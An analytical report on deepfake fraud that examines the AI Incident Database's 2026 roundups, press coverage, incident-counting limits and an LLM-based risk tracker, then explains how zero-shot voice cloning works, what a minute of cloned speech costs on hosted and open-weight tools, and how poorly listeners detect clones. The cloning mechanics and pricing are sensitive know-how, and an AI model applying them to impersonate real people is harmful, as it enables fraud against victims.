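# Cheap voice cloning and video tools in the AI Incident Database's deepfake fraud finding

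## What was claimed in February 2026, and by whom

In deepfake fraud, a criminal uses AI to impersonate a real person. A deepfake is audio, a still image or a video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them. In a typical case, an online advertisement shows a deepfake of a politician or newsreader recommending an investment, and the people who sign up lose their money.

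In the first week of February 2026, a blog post and a newspaper article published four days apart described deepfake fraud as an industry. In the article, a researcher said the barrier to entry, meaning the money, skill, time or access a newcomer needs to run a scam, was almost gone. Voice cloning and video tools come in two forms, and both affect that barrier. A hosted service runs on its maker's computers, so the maker can see what a customer does with it, refuse a request or trace a fake back to an account. An open-weight model can be downloaded and run privately by anyone, and the maker can't control how it is used after that.

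### The database and what it counts

The blog post appeared on the site of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms and near harms involving AI. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which exists to advance the archive, runs it. Contributors send in published accounts, mostly news stories, and a small group of editors sorts them. The archive had reached 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), slides by its executive director, Sean McGregor.

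The editors count incidents by incident ID, the number the database gives to one recorded event or campaign. An ID may rest on a single news story or on many. Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, and McGregor set out the rules in the current edition of their handbook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). They let a coordinated campaign count once if a source presents it as one bounded operation, but usually prefer separate entries where sources document the victims, dates or countries independently. The incidents therefore vary greatly in scale. One ID covers advertisements that reportedly cost 5,000 Swedish investors 500 million kronor, and another covers one Ottawa couple's reported loss of CA$177,023.

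An entry also records an allegation, and the editors do not try to judge whether it is true. They include an event if, based on the published source, the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Most titles of scam entries therefore include "purported" or "reportedly". Atherton and McGregor apply a stricter rule to labels, allowing an editor to tag an incident with voice cloning only if the source explicitly establishes that someone cloned or imitated a particular voice.

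### Atherton's roundup of 2 February

Every few months, Atherton reviews the database's newest entries on its blog. His *AI Incident Roundup* of 2 February 2026 (Atherton, 2026) covered 108 new incident IDs, 1254 to 1361, which the editors had added since the beginning of November. He wrote in the first heading that deepfake-enabled fraud "is now a default business model", and he called impersonation for profit the largest and most repetitive thread in the batch.

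Atherton described a simple scheme. A scammer fakes a clip of a public figure endorsing a product or trading platform and spreads it through a large social network. Viewers who respond are led through steps that end in a money transfer. Atherton found the pattern in Thailand, Sweden, Australia, Greece, Guernsey, Malta and Cyprus, along with what he called a long tail of Elon Musk variants. He also included a group of health cases in which fake doctors recommend wellness products.

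His argument about these cases is at least as much about advertising as about AI. He wrote that a fake need only be "plausible enough, for long enough" to move somebody from noticing a clip to acting on it. He described deepfakes as the front end of an "industrial fraud stack", in which scammers produce clips at low cost, adjust them according to what draws clicks, and rely on the platforms' ad-targeting systems to find an audience. He called the pattern "industrialized plausibility" and summarized it as cheap realism plus distribution plus weak verification. Only the cheap realism comes from voice and video tools, since fraudsters could already exploit distribution and weak verification before voice cloning existed.

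The evidence for this argument is narrower than the heading. Atherton cited nineteen incident IDs in the fraud passage. Eighteen are for scams, mostly video advertisements, and one concerns Meta's advertising systems. He left out two entries from the same batch whose titles describe frauds centred on an AI voice, one about the "Phantom Hacker" scheme and one about a play school owner in Indore, India, who lost ₹97,500 (about $1,080). He named no voice-cloning or video product in the passage, and wrote only "low cost" about price.

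He gave no count for the fraud thread either. Atherton's next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), posted on 5 May, listed 22 of 109 new IDs under synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud, about a fifth of the total and the largest of eleven groups. The word "now" in the February heading may also mislead, because a batch contains the incidents that the editors filed over three months, whenever they occurred. One of the Musk cases dates from October 2023, and an advertisement with a fake of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest from January 2024.

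### The Guardian article of 6 February

Aisha Down's article in The Guardian brought the roundup to general readers. In his May post, Atherton acknowledged that the article, which was about industrialised deepfake fraud, had used his analysis. Down also interviewed people who were not involved in the roundup, and one of them made the boldest claims about the tools.

Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT, told Down that "pretty much anybody" can now produce fake content and that there is "effectively no barrier to entry". Atherton did not go that far in his February post. Mylius works on a separate project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which sorts the database's reports into categories of risk. He also gave Down a monthly count of fraud incidents from that work.

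How far his remarks can be relied on depends partly on how the tracker works. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) described a program that calls a language model twice for every incident. The first call summarises the reports, identifies the harms and assigns the incident to a risk category, such as the one for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The second scores the severity of each harm using only the structured list of harms, so that commentary in the original reports does not affect the score. His spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity score one or two points away from a human reader's, and he asked readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative.

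His statement about the barrier to entry is an informed opinion, since he built the tracker and knows the incident reports well. It cannot be confirmed from the tracker's categories, which, as he described them, do not record what a scammer paid for a tool, how long the fake took to make or what the scammer knew beforehand.

Fred Heiding of Harvard, Down's other expert on the technology, rated voice cloning as excellent but saw room for video to improve, a difference that the phrase "fake content" obscures. His assessment fits awkwardly with the roundup, because Atherton's examples are mostly videos and he passed over the two voice cases. The conflict is only partial, because a video advertisement can include a cloned voice as well as a manipulated face. Still, evidence that voice cloning works well does not necessarily apply to video. The article also describes a video call in Singapore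 and a job interview, where a fake must be convincing in conversation, which is harder than in a recorded clip.

The £9.4bn that Down gave for UK losses covers fraud of every kind, though a reader of an article about deepfakes could easily take it for the cost of deepfakes alone. The figure probably comes from *£9.4 billion stolen from UK consumers in a year* (2025), a press release by the British fraud-prevention service Cifas. It reported a survey of 2,000 adults in which one in five had lost money to a scam within twelve months, at an average of £878.60 each. Scaling those results up to the UK's adult population gives roughly £9.4bn. Shopping scams were the most common type, affecting 45% of victims, and Cifas gave no separate figure for scams that involved a deepfake. The interviews took place in February and March 2025, so the estimate also predates most of the events in Atherton's batch.

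The article also misnames Roger Cook, the premier of Western Australia, as "Robert Cook." Scammers used his likeness in a YouTube advertisement that the database lists as Incident 1261.

Other outlets condensed the story further. Three days after Down's article, TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) presented the roundup as a study and described the tools as "surprisingly cheap, accessible and effective". Atherton had reviewed new entries in an archive but had not bought, timed or tested any tool.

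### Four claims in one

The public came away in February with the impression that anyone can now commit deepfake fraud. That impression combines four claims: the tools are cheap, they need no skill, their output is good enough to deceive, and more people commit fraud as a result. Each can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Price ought to be the easiest to settle, since companies publish what they charge for a hosted service and anyone can work out what it costs to run an open-weight model. But it is difficult to decide which costs to include. Atherton's "low cost" refers only to making the clips. A newcomer to scamming also has to pay for advertisements, social media accounts and a means of collecting stolen money.

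Claims about the skill needed to make a deepfake tend to get mixed up with claims about how much recorded material is needed. In ABC's *Deepfake AI ad featuring WA Premier Roger Cook prompts latest scam warning* (2025), Western Australia's consumer protection commissioner, Trish Blake, said that a deepfake needs no more than ten seconds of a person's video and voice. The person making it might still need a lot of practice, or none. The database's summary of the case applies Blake's general remark to the Cook video itself, describing it as reportedly using under ten seconds of real footage and voice. A proper test of the skill required would involve watching beginners use the tools to see how far they get, including what happens when a hosted service refuses them.

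Whether a fake is good enough depends on where the victim encounters it. Blake told ABC that anyone who watched the Cook advertisement slowly could see that the lips were out of sync with the words and that the hands looked odd. But it ran as a pop-up in the middle of other programmes, where viewers could not replay it. A flawed fake might work well there, since Atherton's standard is only that it be plausible for long enough. The same flaws could expose a fake call to a company's finance department, where the target can ask questions. So an experiment in which people fail to tell real clips from fakes is useful evidence, but it does not measure how often scams succeed.

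The fourth claim is about causes and is the hardest to establish, because it needs a count of people who commit fraud, while the database counts events and campaigns. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which houses the tracker, reports that the share of incidents in its fraud category rose every year from 2021 to 2025. New offenders could explain that rise, but so equally could established gangs making more advertisements, journalists writing more about deepfakes, or editors looking harder. Editors' habits matter a good deal. Atherton is credited with 902 new incidents on the database's leaderboard, against 156 for all anonymous contributors together, and early in 2026 he was running concentrated searches of news sources in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for cases the archive had missed. The database can also undercount fraud. Atherton regards the archive as a fraction of what happens, and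 many victims' stories never reach a newspaper.

The two men's accounts are also in tension, which the coverage did not address. An "industrial fraud stack" suggests organised operators with staff, advertising budgets and channels for moving money, while "pretty much anybody" suggests amateurs. Both descriptions could hold if anyone can now make a fake but running a scam is still largely limited to people with those resources. In that case, cheap voice and video tools would mainly have made existing fraudsters more productive.

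## What the incident records say about tools and numbers

### Which tools the records name

The AI Incident Database does not show which products made the fakes in Atherton's fraud passage. Each record has one field for the AI system's developer and another for the system itself. Incidents 1256 (Sweden), 1293 (a fake video of the president of Cyprus) and 1260 (the Forrest advertisement) all list the developers as "Deepfake technology developers" and "Synthetic audio generation technology developers". The database files the Guernsey case (Incident 1288) under "Unknown generative AI tools" and the Malta case (Incident 1290) under "Unknown generative AI systems".

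Those five records, out of the nineteen that Atherton cited, have placeholders where a product's name would go. The titles of the other fourteen don't mention a voice or video generator, though their fields might. HeyGen, a well-known AI video company, is missing from all nineteen. As of August 2026, its page in the AI Incident Database listed only one incident, which dates from 2024. That page and the titles are the only evidence here about which products the other fourteen records include.

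The company names in these fields relate to parts of the scam other than making the deepfakes. The Swedish record lists Meta among the "implicated AI systems", apparently because the advertisements ran on its platforms. The Forrest record lists Facebook and Meta there too, and it lists "Quantum AI", the fake trading platform, among those who deployed the deepfake. A count of companies across these records would rank Meta above every maker of voice or video software, even though the records contain no evidence that Meta's software made any of the clips.

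The generic labels are also too broad to identify a technique. The AI Incident Database's *Deepfake technology* page covers a still image of an explosion near the Pentagon, nude pictures of schoolgirls in New Jersey, a doctored satellite photograph, and the video call that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The label doesn't show whether the Swedish scammers altered the mouth in real footage to fit new words, put one person's face on another's body, or generated a whole figure. "Synthetic audio" could likewise mean a copy of somebody's voice or an off-the-shelf computer voice. The editors also use the labels inconsistently. "Deepfake technology" is the developer in some records and the system in others, and the Forrest record lists "Synthetic audio generation technology developers" as a system.

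Victims and reporters usually can't name the product used. Atherton's February list, which sets out the fraud cases, also includes records about chatbots, and their titles often name the product, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Perplexity. People who use a chatbot know which one they opened, but someone who loses money to an advertisement has seen only the finished clip, and it is the scammer who knows which software made it. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, an undated page about alleged developers, the developer is unknown in almost half of all reported incidents, not just those involving fraud.

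The incident records neither support nor undermine the claim that the tools are cheap, because they don't name the products used. Without a product's name, a reader can't look up its price or tell whether a clip came from a hosted service or an open-weight model.

### HeyGen, ElevenLabs and Incident 683

An older scam record in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 683* from March 2024, does contain product names. It lists as developers HeyGen, a Los Angeles company that specialises in realistic digital avatars, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic speech. According to its description, scammers used tools from both companies to make deepfakes of four women, Michel Janse, Olga Loiek, Shadé Zahrai and Carrie Williams, but the reporting behind the record supports much less than that.

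The evidence about HeyGen concerns Loiek, a Ukrainian student at the University of Pennsylvania. Her double appeared on Chinese social media speaking Mandarin, a language she does not know, and praising Vladimir Putin. The Washington Post's *AI hustlers stole women’s faces to put in ads* (2024) attributed some of these videos to a HeyGen cloning tool, based on a recording of direct messages that Loiek had shared with the newspaper. VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, separately reported in *Ukrainian YouTuber Finds Her AI Clone Selling Russian Goods on Chinese Internet* that some of the videos on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, carried HeyGen's logo. It also found a tutorial that used a clip of Loiek to demonstrate the service. HeyGen's rules at the time required the consent of the person shown, and VOA could not establish how the makers had got round them.

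The evidence implicating ElevenLabs is much weaker. The Washington Post named ElevenLabs and HeyGen as examples of firms whose tools let scammers clone a voice and animate a speaker's lips, and noted that neither had responded to requests for comment. It did not connect ElevenLabs with any of the women's videos. It wrote only that scammers had "probably" used the new AI tools for the YouTube commercial in which Janse's double promoted an erectile dysfunction supplement.

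The scammers who used Williams's face in an advertisement took the sound from an existing YouTube video of an adult film actress, Lana Smalls, so they did not need a voice generator. The advertisement was grainy and badly edited. It was still on YouTube when the Post's reporters found it, and YouTube suspended the advertiser's account after the reporters asked about it.

The Post's article does not mention Zahrai. The record's only other source is a New York Times story about the Chinese videos, so any evidence about her or ElevenLabs would have to come from that story. The record's description can be read as eight claims, one for each pairing of a company and a woman, and the Post and VOA together documented one of them.

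Editors enter a company's name when they believe a source supports it. The AI Incident Database's *ElevenLabs* page also includes incidents about celebrity voices on 4chan and Reddit, Islamic State propaganda, and conspiracy videos on TikTok. Editors probably used placeholders in the February fraud records because reporters did not know which companies were involved, not because the editors were reluctant to name them.

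The only attribution that holds up is to HeyGen, a hosted service whose logo was visible on some of the clips. That may not be a coincidence, since a scammer who runs an open-weight model privately has no reason to add a logo. A list of named tools compiled from news reports would probably overrepresent hosted services, because outsiders can recognise them.

### Who established that AI was used

A person who sees their own face in an advertisement can say with authority that they never recorded it. That establishes impersonation but not the use of AI, since the scammers could have dubbed real footage with an actor's voice or put an invented quotation beside a photograph. The editors' test for including an event depends on somebody having established whether AI was used, and who did so varies a good deal between records.

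The Swedish record draws on four news reports, one from the broadcaster TV4, two from Swedish Radio and one from the news site Omni. They describe pump-and-dump schemes, in which fraudsters buy a share, persuade others to buy it so that the price rises, and then sell. Swedish Radio reported that such scams on social media had cost at least 5,000 small savers half a billion kronor (about $52.5 million) during 2025, or about 100,000 kronor each. That total covers all pump-and-dump scams on social media, but the title of the AI Incident Database entry gives it as the amount taken by deepfake advertisements. Some of the savers may well have acted on a deepfake, while others may have followed a written tip from an account with a stolen name, and the total does not separate them.

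The Swedish reports also differ on what the AI did. TV4 and Omni wrote about fake profiles that fraudsters had created with AI, while Swedish Radio used the phrase "AI-powered deepfake investment scams" in a headline. A fake profile might consist of a portrait and text, with no video or voice. Günter Mårder, an investor, and Gabriel Mellqvist, a financial journalist, could confirm that the profiles using their identities were not theirs. The record names nobody who examined a clip to find out how the scammers made it.

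The Cypriot record is smaller than the Swedish one but connects the deepfake with the money much more directly, because the losses belong to people who saw a particular fake. Its only source is a story from the news site In-Cyprus about a warning by the authorities. About 15 people had each lost between €10,000 and €15,000 to a fake investment platform after seeing a video of President Nikos Christodoulides, for a total of roughly €150,000 to €225,000. According to that story, officials judged the video to be AI-generated, but the AI Incident Database keeps the word "purportedly" in its description.

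Incident 1509 is the hardest of these cases to assess. Atherton's August 2026 list dates it 1 January 2020. According to its title, Wayne Luxon, a self-employed father from Somerset, reportedly lost £140,000 after a Facebook "deepfake" of Martin Lewis, the British consumer-finance journalist, promoted a cryptocurrency scam. The date is probably a placeholder for an unknown exact date, since the database also uses it for a worldwide investment fraud that went on for years. The title's usual "reportedly" applies only to the loss, and the "deepfake" is stated as fact.

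The advertisement could have been a deepfake even in 2020. Another record, 1336, concerns an Indian party's deepfake videos of the politician Manoj Tiwari in the Delhi election of February that year. But a scammer in 2020 could also have used a photograph of Lewis or a crudely edited clip, and a victim describing the advertisement years later may call it a deepfake because the word has since become common. Only a saved copy of the advertisement could show which it was. If the date is roughly right, the case is poor evidence that the barrier to entry has fallen recently, because either a simpler fake was enough to take £140,000 or somebody made a deepfake well before the present tools arrived.

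Some records have stronger evidence. Newsreaders from the broadcaster Thai PBS appear in Incident 1255, and its fact-checking unit found an original recording behind the fake with an ordinary web search. The original had no connection with the investment offer. Finding it shows that somebody altered a real recording, which a denial can't show, but it doesn't identify the software.

The Medical Chamber of Slovenia was similarly specific in a November 2026 warning, which the AI Incident Database lists as Incident 1819. It said fraudsters had altered the content and sound of a real video of the surgeon Erik Brecelj so that he appeared to recommend a parasite remedy called Detoxil Water. Even a criminal case can leave the technique unclear. For a Taiwanese romance scam that ended in 57 indictments, the news headline uses the term "voice-cloning", while the database's title uses "AI voice-changing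 software". Unlike a clone, a voice changer disguises the voice of a person who is actually talking.

### What the fraud counts measure

Several people have tried to quantify these records. According to Mylius in The Guardian, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation had been the largest category of incidents in 11 of the previous 12 months. This figure came from the MIT tracker, which uses a language model to sort the incidents, so its accuracy depends first on whether the model sorts them as a careful person would.

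The tracker's team tested this in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the raw reports of ten incidents and classified them under the same instructions the model receives. They were not allowed to use anything they already knew about the events. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one answer for each incident. The team compared eight language models' answers with these agreed answers.

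"Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" is one of the 24 narrow risk categories, so the relevant result for fraud is how well the models chose among those categories. The leading models agreed with the settled answers about ten percentage points less often than the two reviewers had agreed with each other, a difference of one incident in a sample of ten. The pilot is mildly reassuring about the sorting in general, but only two of the ten incidents came from the broader group that includes fraud, so it provides very little evidence about the fraud category.

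The choice of model also affects the results. When the team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, repeated its own answer 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The MIT AI Risk Repository planned to sort the whole database again with a better model and revised instructions, so the monthly figures that Mylius gave in February may change. The exercise also could not detect news stories that were wrong about the use of AI, because reviewers and models had to take the stories as given.

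Even if every incident were sorted correctly, "largest category in 11 of 12 months" would give only the category's rank. With 24 categories, the largest can hold a small share of the incidents, and it can stay the largest while its numbers fall. This category is also broader than deepfake fraud. Incidents can qualify without a faked face or voice, and the category includes Incident 683, in which many of the videos praised Russia or sold Russian groceries to Chinese viewers.

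The news site Cybernews came closer to counting deepfake fraud itself. TechRound (2026) reported that Cybernews staff sorted all 346 incidents the database logged for 2025 by type. Deepfakes were involved in 179 and fraud in 132, with 107 involving both. By that count, about four in five AI frauds used a deepfake, and deepfake fraud made up 31% of all incidents that year. This is the best numerical support for Atherton's heading, and the four-in-five figure fits his description of impersonation as the usual method.

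The meaning of "2025" in that tally is less clear. If it refers to when the events happened, the total has since gone up, because at least nine of the fraud cases in Atherton's August 2026 list are dated 2025. If it refers to when the editors added them, the total includes older events such as the Forrest advertisement of January 2024.

Atherton's own groupings give lower shares for fraud. He put 22 of 109 IDs in the fraud group in May 2026 and 27 of 148 new IDs in August. At least 26 of the 108 titles in the February list describe a scam, including the 18 he cited.

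| Count | What it covers | Fraud | All incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews, in TechRound | Logged for 2025 | 132 | 346 | 38% |
| Titles listed by Atherton, February 2026 | IDs added November to January | at least 26 | 108 | at least 24% |
| Atherton, May 2026 | IDs added February to April | 22 | 109 | 20% |
| Atherton, August 2026 | IDs added May to July | 27 | 148 | 18% |

The boundaries of the group changed between roundups, from "synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud" in May to a category that also included "fraud infrastructure" in August, so the last three rows are not evidence that AI fraud became less prominent while the press was describing an industry in full growth. The gap between Cybernews and Atherton shows how much the results depend on who sorts the incidents. For example, a fake doctor who sells a useless cream could go under fraud, health misinformation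 or misuse of a likeness.

### Why the counts are not rates

The database can't be used to calculate a rate because it has no denominator, such as the number of scam advertisements that ran or the number of people who saw one. It also has no consistent procedure for finding cases, so a change in the count may reflect a change in the search. Atherton wrote in August 2026 that concentrations in the batch "should not be interpreted as measures of how frequently harms occurred", and he called his categories editorial groupings.

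A fraud can enter the database only if someone reports it, and the amount of news coverage affects whether the editors find it. The Arup fraud, with a reported loss of $25 million, has 30 reports, while the Swedish scams, which reportedly cost about twice as much, have four. Arup was a single dramatic event at an international company, whereas the Swedish losses were spread over thousands of savers and came to light mainly in the Swedish press. Each counts as one incident, so the extra stories about Arup do not inflate the total. But the editors are very unlikely to miss a fraud that attracts thirty stories, and they can easily miss one that attracts a single story in a small country.

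The totals depend heavily on where the editors look. Nine of the 22 fraud IDs in the May batch come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, part of the region that Atherton was then searching. Seven of the nine concern events in 2023 or 2024, including a 2023 fake of the footballer Luka Modrić. These entries don't show that fraud in the region rose in the spring of 2026, but they are useful additions to the record because scammers pick faces that local people trust and the English-language press rarely notices.

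Mylius's figure measures the ranking of categories, and the Kosovo entries show how a search can change that ranking. AI-generated media around Kosovo's election prompted Atherton to work backwards through the country's local news. In the August roundup, fraud came first with 27 IDs and political influence came second with 25, of which 14 were from Kosovo. Without that search, the political group would have had 11. With three more Kosovan entries, it would have overtaken fraud, and readers of the totals might have concluded that swaying voters had replaced stealing money as the main use of deepfakes.

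The database also keeps adding old cases. At least 15 of the 27 fraud IDs in the August batch have incident dates before May 2026, when the period it covers began, and the oldest is Luxon's. Counts for the most recent months are therefore lower than they will eventually be, and the totals in any chart of incidents by year change after publication.

The unit of counting is the least stable part of these records, because a single incident ID can cover very different amounts of fraud. ID 715 covers more than 400 supposedly AI-driven scams that reportedly cost Australians $8 million in 2023. The Taiwanese romance scam, with more than 20,000 alleged victims, and the Cypriot video, with about 15, each have one ID. The Washington Post reported nearly 5,000 videos of Loiek's double alone across Chinese social media, and those share a single ID with the fakes of three other women. If cheaper tools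 allowed an established gang to make a hundred times as many advertisements, the database might show no change, provided that reporters treated the output as one campaign.

The number of recorded frauds can also rise without a new fraud, as it did with the Forrest advertisement, one of the cases in the February roundup. The AI Incident Database keeps a single entry, 1236, for Quantum AI and related investment scams around the world. It has 28 reports, one of which is about more than 100 fake advertisements featuring Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. The editors added the Forrest advertisement to that entry on 30 October 2025. Nine days later they gave it its own ID, 1260, which raised the count by one, although the advertisement dated from January 2024 and was already in the archive.

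New entries have been arriving faster. Atherton posted another roundup, covering August to October, on 6 November 2026, and by the middle of that month IDs in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828. That is 210 above the last ID in the August batch, in about three and a half months, compared with 108 in the three months before the February post. The increase could come from more harm, more thorough searching, or splitting campaigns into more entries, and the ID numbers alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

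## How a voice is cloned and what it costs

The incident records rarely identify the software used to make a fake, but voice-cloning tools are easy to examine. Companies publish their prices, researchers release models that anyone can download, and several teams have tested whether listeners can tell a clone from the real person.

### From a short sample to new speech

Older speech synthesisers learned a single voice from many hours of one person's recordings. In zero-shot cloning, developers train a model once on a very large number of speakers, and it can then copy the voice of someone outside that group from one short sample. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks of synthetic voices, traces the approach to YourTTS, a model by Casanova and colleagues.

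Cloning takes three steps. First, software converts the sample into a form that the speech model can use. This can be a speaker representation, a list of a few hundred numbers that summarises how a person sounds, whatever they are saying. Two recordings of one person should produce lists that point in nearly the same direction. Engineers measure this with cosine similarity, a score that reaches 1 when the directions match exactly. Alternatively, the software can compress the sample and place it before the new speech as an audio prompt, so that the model in effect continues the recording.

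Next, the model combines the sample with the text of the message and produces a compact description of the new speech. This may be a series of speech tokens, which are codes for short slices of sound, or a spectrogram, which charts the sound's energy at each frequency over time. Finally, a decoder turns the description into a waveform, the signal a loudspeaker plays.

Cloning can run on modest hardware largely because the model works with a compact description of speech. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) presents a small cloning model with its own codec, the program that compresses speech and restores it. The codec uses 15 frames for each second of sound, so a minute of speech takes 900 frames, while the finished waveform has more than 2.6 million values.

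Token-based models handle the middle step much as a chatbot handles text. VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2023, is the best-known early example. If the text is x, the sample is s and the new speech is a sequence of tokens c₁ to c_T, the model gives the sequence this probability:

p(c₁, …, c_T | x, s) = ∏ p(c_t | c₁, …, c_{t−1}, x, s), for t = 1 to T

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the tokens before it, the words to be spoken and the sample s. The model chooses a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the message ends. Since every factor depends on s, the new speech tends to keep the sample's voice and pace, and sometimes its background noise. Many codecs use several codes for each frame, which makes the formula more complicated, but the principle is the same. The model usually chooses tokens partly at random, so the same script comes out slightly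 differently each time.

Flow-matching models such as F5-TTS generate all the frames of a clip together. They start from random noise in the shape of a spectrogram, z, and a neural network predicts how each point should change to become speech:

dz/dt = v(z, t, x, s), from t = 0 (noise) to t = 1 (speech)

In training, developers blend real spectrograms with noise in different proportions, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the speech. To make a new clip, the software follows the predicted direction in a limited number of small steps. The clip's length has to be set at the start, whereas a token-based model determines the length as it generates. Some systems combine the two methods, using tokens for the content and flow matching for the spectrogram.

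A model that wasn't designed to clone voices can be adapted to do so. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes adding one layer to a model that generates video and sound from a written description, then training it for a comparatively short time. The layer's weights start at zero, so it has no effect at first, and the voice sample gains influence as training proceeds. In a test with 30 speakers, software rated the model's output as closer to the original voices than that of five dedicated cloning systems. Publishing a speech model without a cloning feature may therefore not prevent cloning, because someone else could add it.

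### What a minute of cloned speech costs

Hosted services and open-weight models can both clone a person's voice from a short sample. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, gave ElevenLabs two recordings of each speaker. The clips used in the study averaged about five seconds. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, made each clone from a single recording, using Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial service, and CosyVoice 2, an open-weight model. Their recordings averaged about 12 seconds. These amounts are close to the ten seconds that Western Australia's consumer protection commissioner mentioned. Siwei Lyu (2025), a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, wrote in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that only "a few seconds" are needed for a convincing clone.

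The table compares a current hosted model with a current open-weight one, using figures from ElevenLabs and Clark and colleagues.

| | ElevenLabs v4 Turbo | ZONOS3-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Hosted service | Open-weight model |
| Hardware | The company's computers | The user's laptop or smartphone |
| Languages | More than 90 | Tested on 55 language sets |
| Speed | Delay of about 0.1 seconds | Real time |
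| List price | $0.04 per 1,000 characters | No charge per character |

ZONOS3-Mini has 886 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they would take up about 1.8 GB. Its developers released the weights and the code for running and training the model. A licence can forbid impersonation but is unlikely to deter someone already planning a fraud. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) warns that zero-shot cloning may enable impersonation and attempts to fool systems that verify speakers.

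To work out the price of a message, it makes sense to start with a model that researchers have tested on listeners. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made their clones with ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2, which now costs $0.08 per 1,000 characters. The company treats 1,000 characters as about a minute of speech, so the calculation for a one-minute message is:

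1,000 characters × ($0.08 ÷ 1,000) = $0.08

Google charges $60 per million characters for its cloning product, Instant custom voice, according to Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing*. At that rate, the same message would cost 6 cents, twice as much as with a ready-made voice from Google's Chirp 3 range.

A real message might cost a little more, because a fast talker fits more characters into a minute. The scam scripts in one experiment averaged 49 words for 10 to 15 seconds of speech, or roughly 1,400 characters a minute, which would cost 11 cents. Someone who made three versions of a minute-long message and kept the best would still pay only about 34 cents for the speech.

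A newcomer has to buy a subscription rather than a single minute of speech, but the cheapest paid plan at ElevenLabs costs only $6 a month ($1 for the first month) and includes about 75 minutes from its most expensive models. Open-weight models therefore save a scammer very little money, and their main attraction is privacy.

Hiring someone to clone a voice can cost far more than the software. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, paid Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, $150 to make the audio. Carpenter used ElevenLabs, which then offered instant cloning from $5 a month. Generating the 40 seconds of speech would cost about 5 cents at today's price. Kramer paid thirty times the monthly fee for a task that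 needed little expertise, which suggests that many people who want a clone would still rather hire someone than learn to make one.

The Biden case also shows that cloning was already cheap two years before Atherton's roundup. ElevenLabs' lowest subscription has risen by a dollar since then, so a fall in that price can't explain any growth in fraud during 2025. Better quality or wider awareness of the tools might explain it. List prices don't show what criminals charge one another for cloned voices.

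### Whether listeners can tell

A voice clone can succeed or fail at sounding human and, separately, at sounding like a particular person. A scammer who poses as a bank official needs only the first, but one who poses as somebody's daughter needs both.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested 604 listeners on voice clones of 220 people. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be artificial. They judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. The median listener answered "same" for every pair of real recordings of one person, and for 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices. The other 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices,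 where guessing would give 50%.

Lavan and colleagues found clones even harder to recognise. They ran three experiments, each with 50 British listeners, using 40 real voices, clones of the same people, and 40 generic AI voices that didn't copy anyone. When listeners heard only clones and real voices, they labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they heard all three kinds together, they labelled 70% of the clones, 72% of the real voices and only 39% of the generic voices as human.

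Two features of the study favoured the clones. Lavan and colleagues used about four minutes of audio for each one, rather than a few seconds. They also removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, including the real ones, so that listeners would compare only clean speech. That was a reasonable control, but it may have removed signs of a real person. In Barrington's study, listeners unanimously classified only six recordings correctly. All six were real and contained mouth clicks, background noise and plenty of hesitation.

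*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) is the largest study of the two questions so far, but it covers only naturalness. It collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game, with fakes from 138 systems. Players recognised 71% of the fakes, almost the same as in a similar game in 2021. They recognised 77% of fakes from flow-matching models, 66% from token-based models and 61% from commercial services. Token-based models dominate open-source speech, so commercial fakes are only somewhat harder to recognise than those from models people can download.

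Their main finding was that players correctly identified 64% of real voices, down from 73% in 2021. Müller and Choong concluded that people have become more suspicious of recordings in general. They may be right, but a different selection of real clips could also explain part of the drop. Müller works for both the Fraunhofer research institute and Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices. The finding that commercial voices are the most convincing favors companies like Resemble AI, but the data are public, so other researchers can check it.

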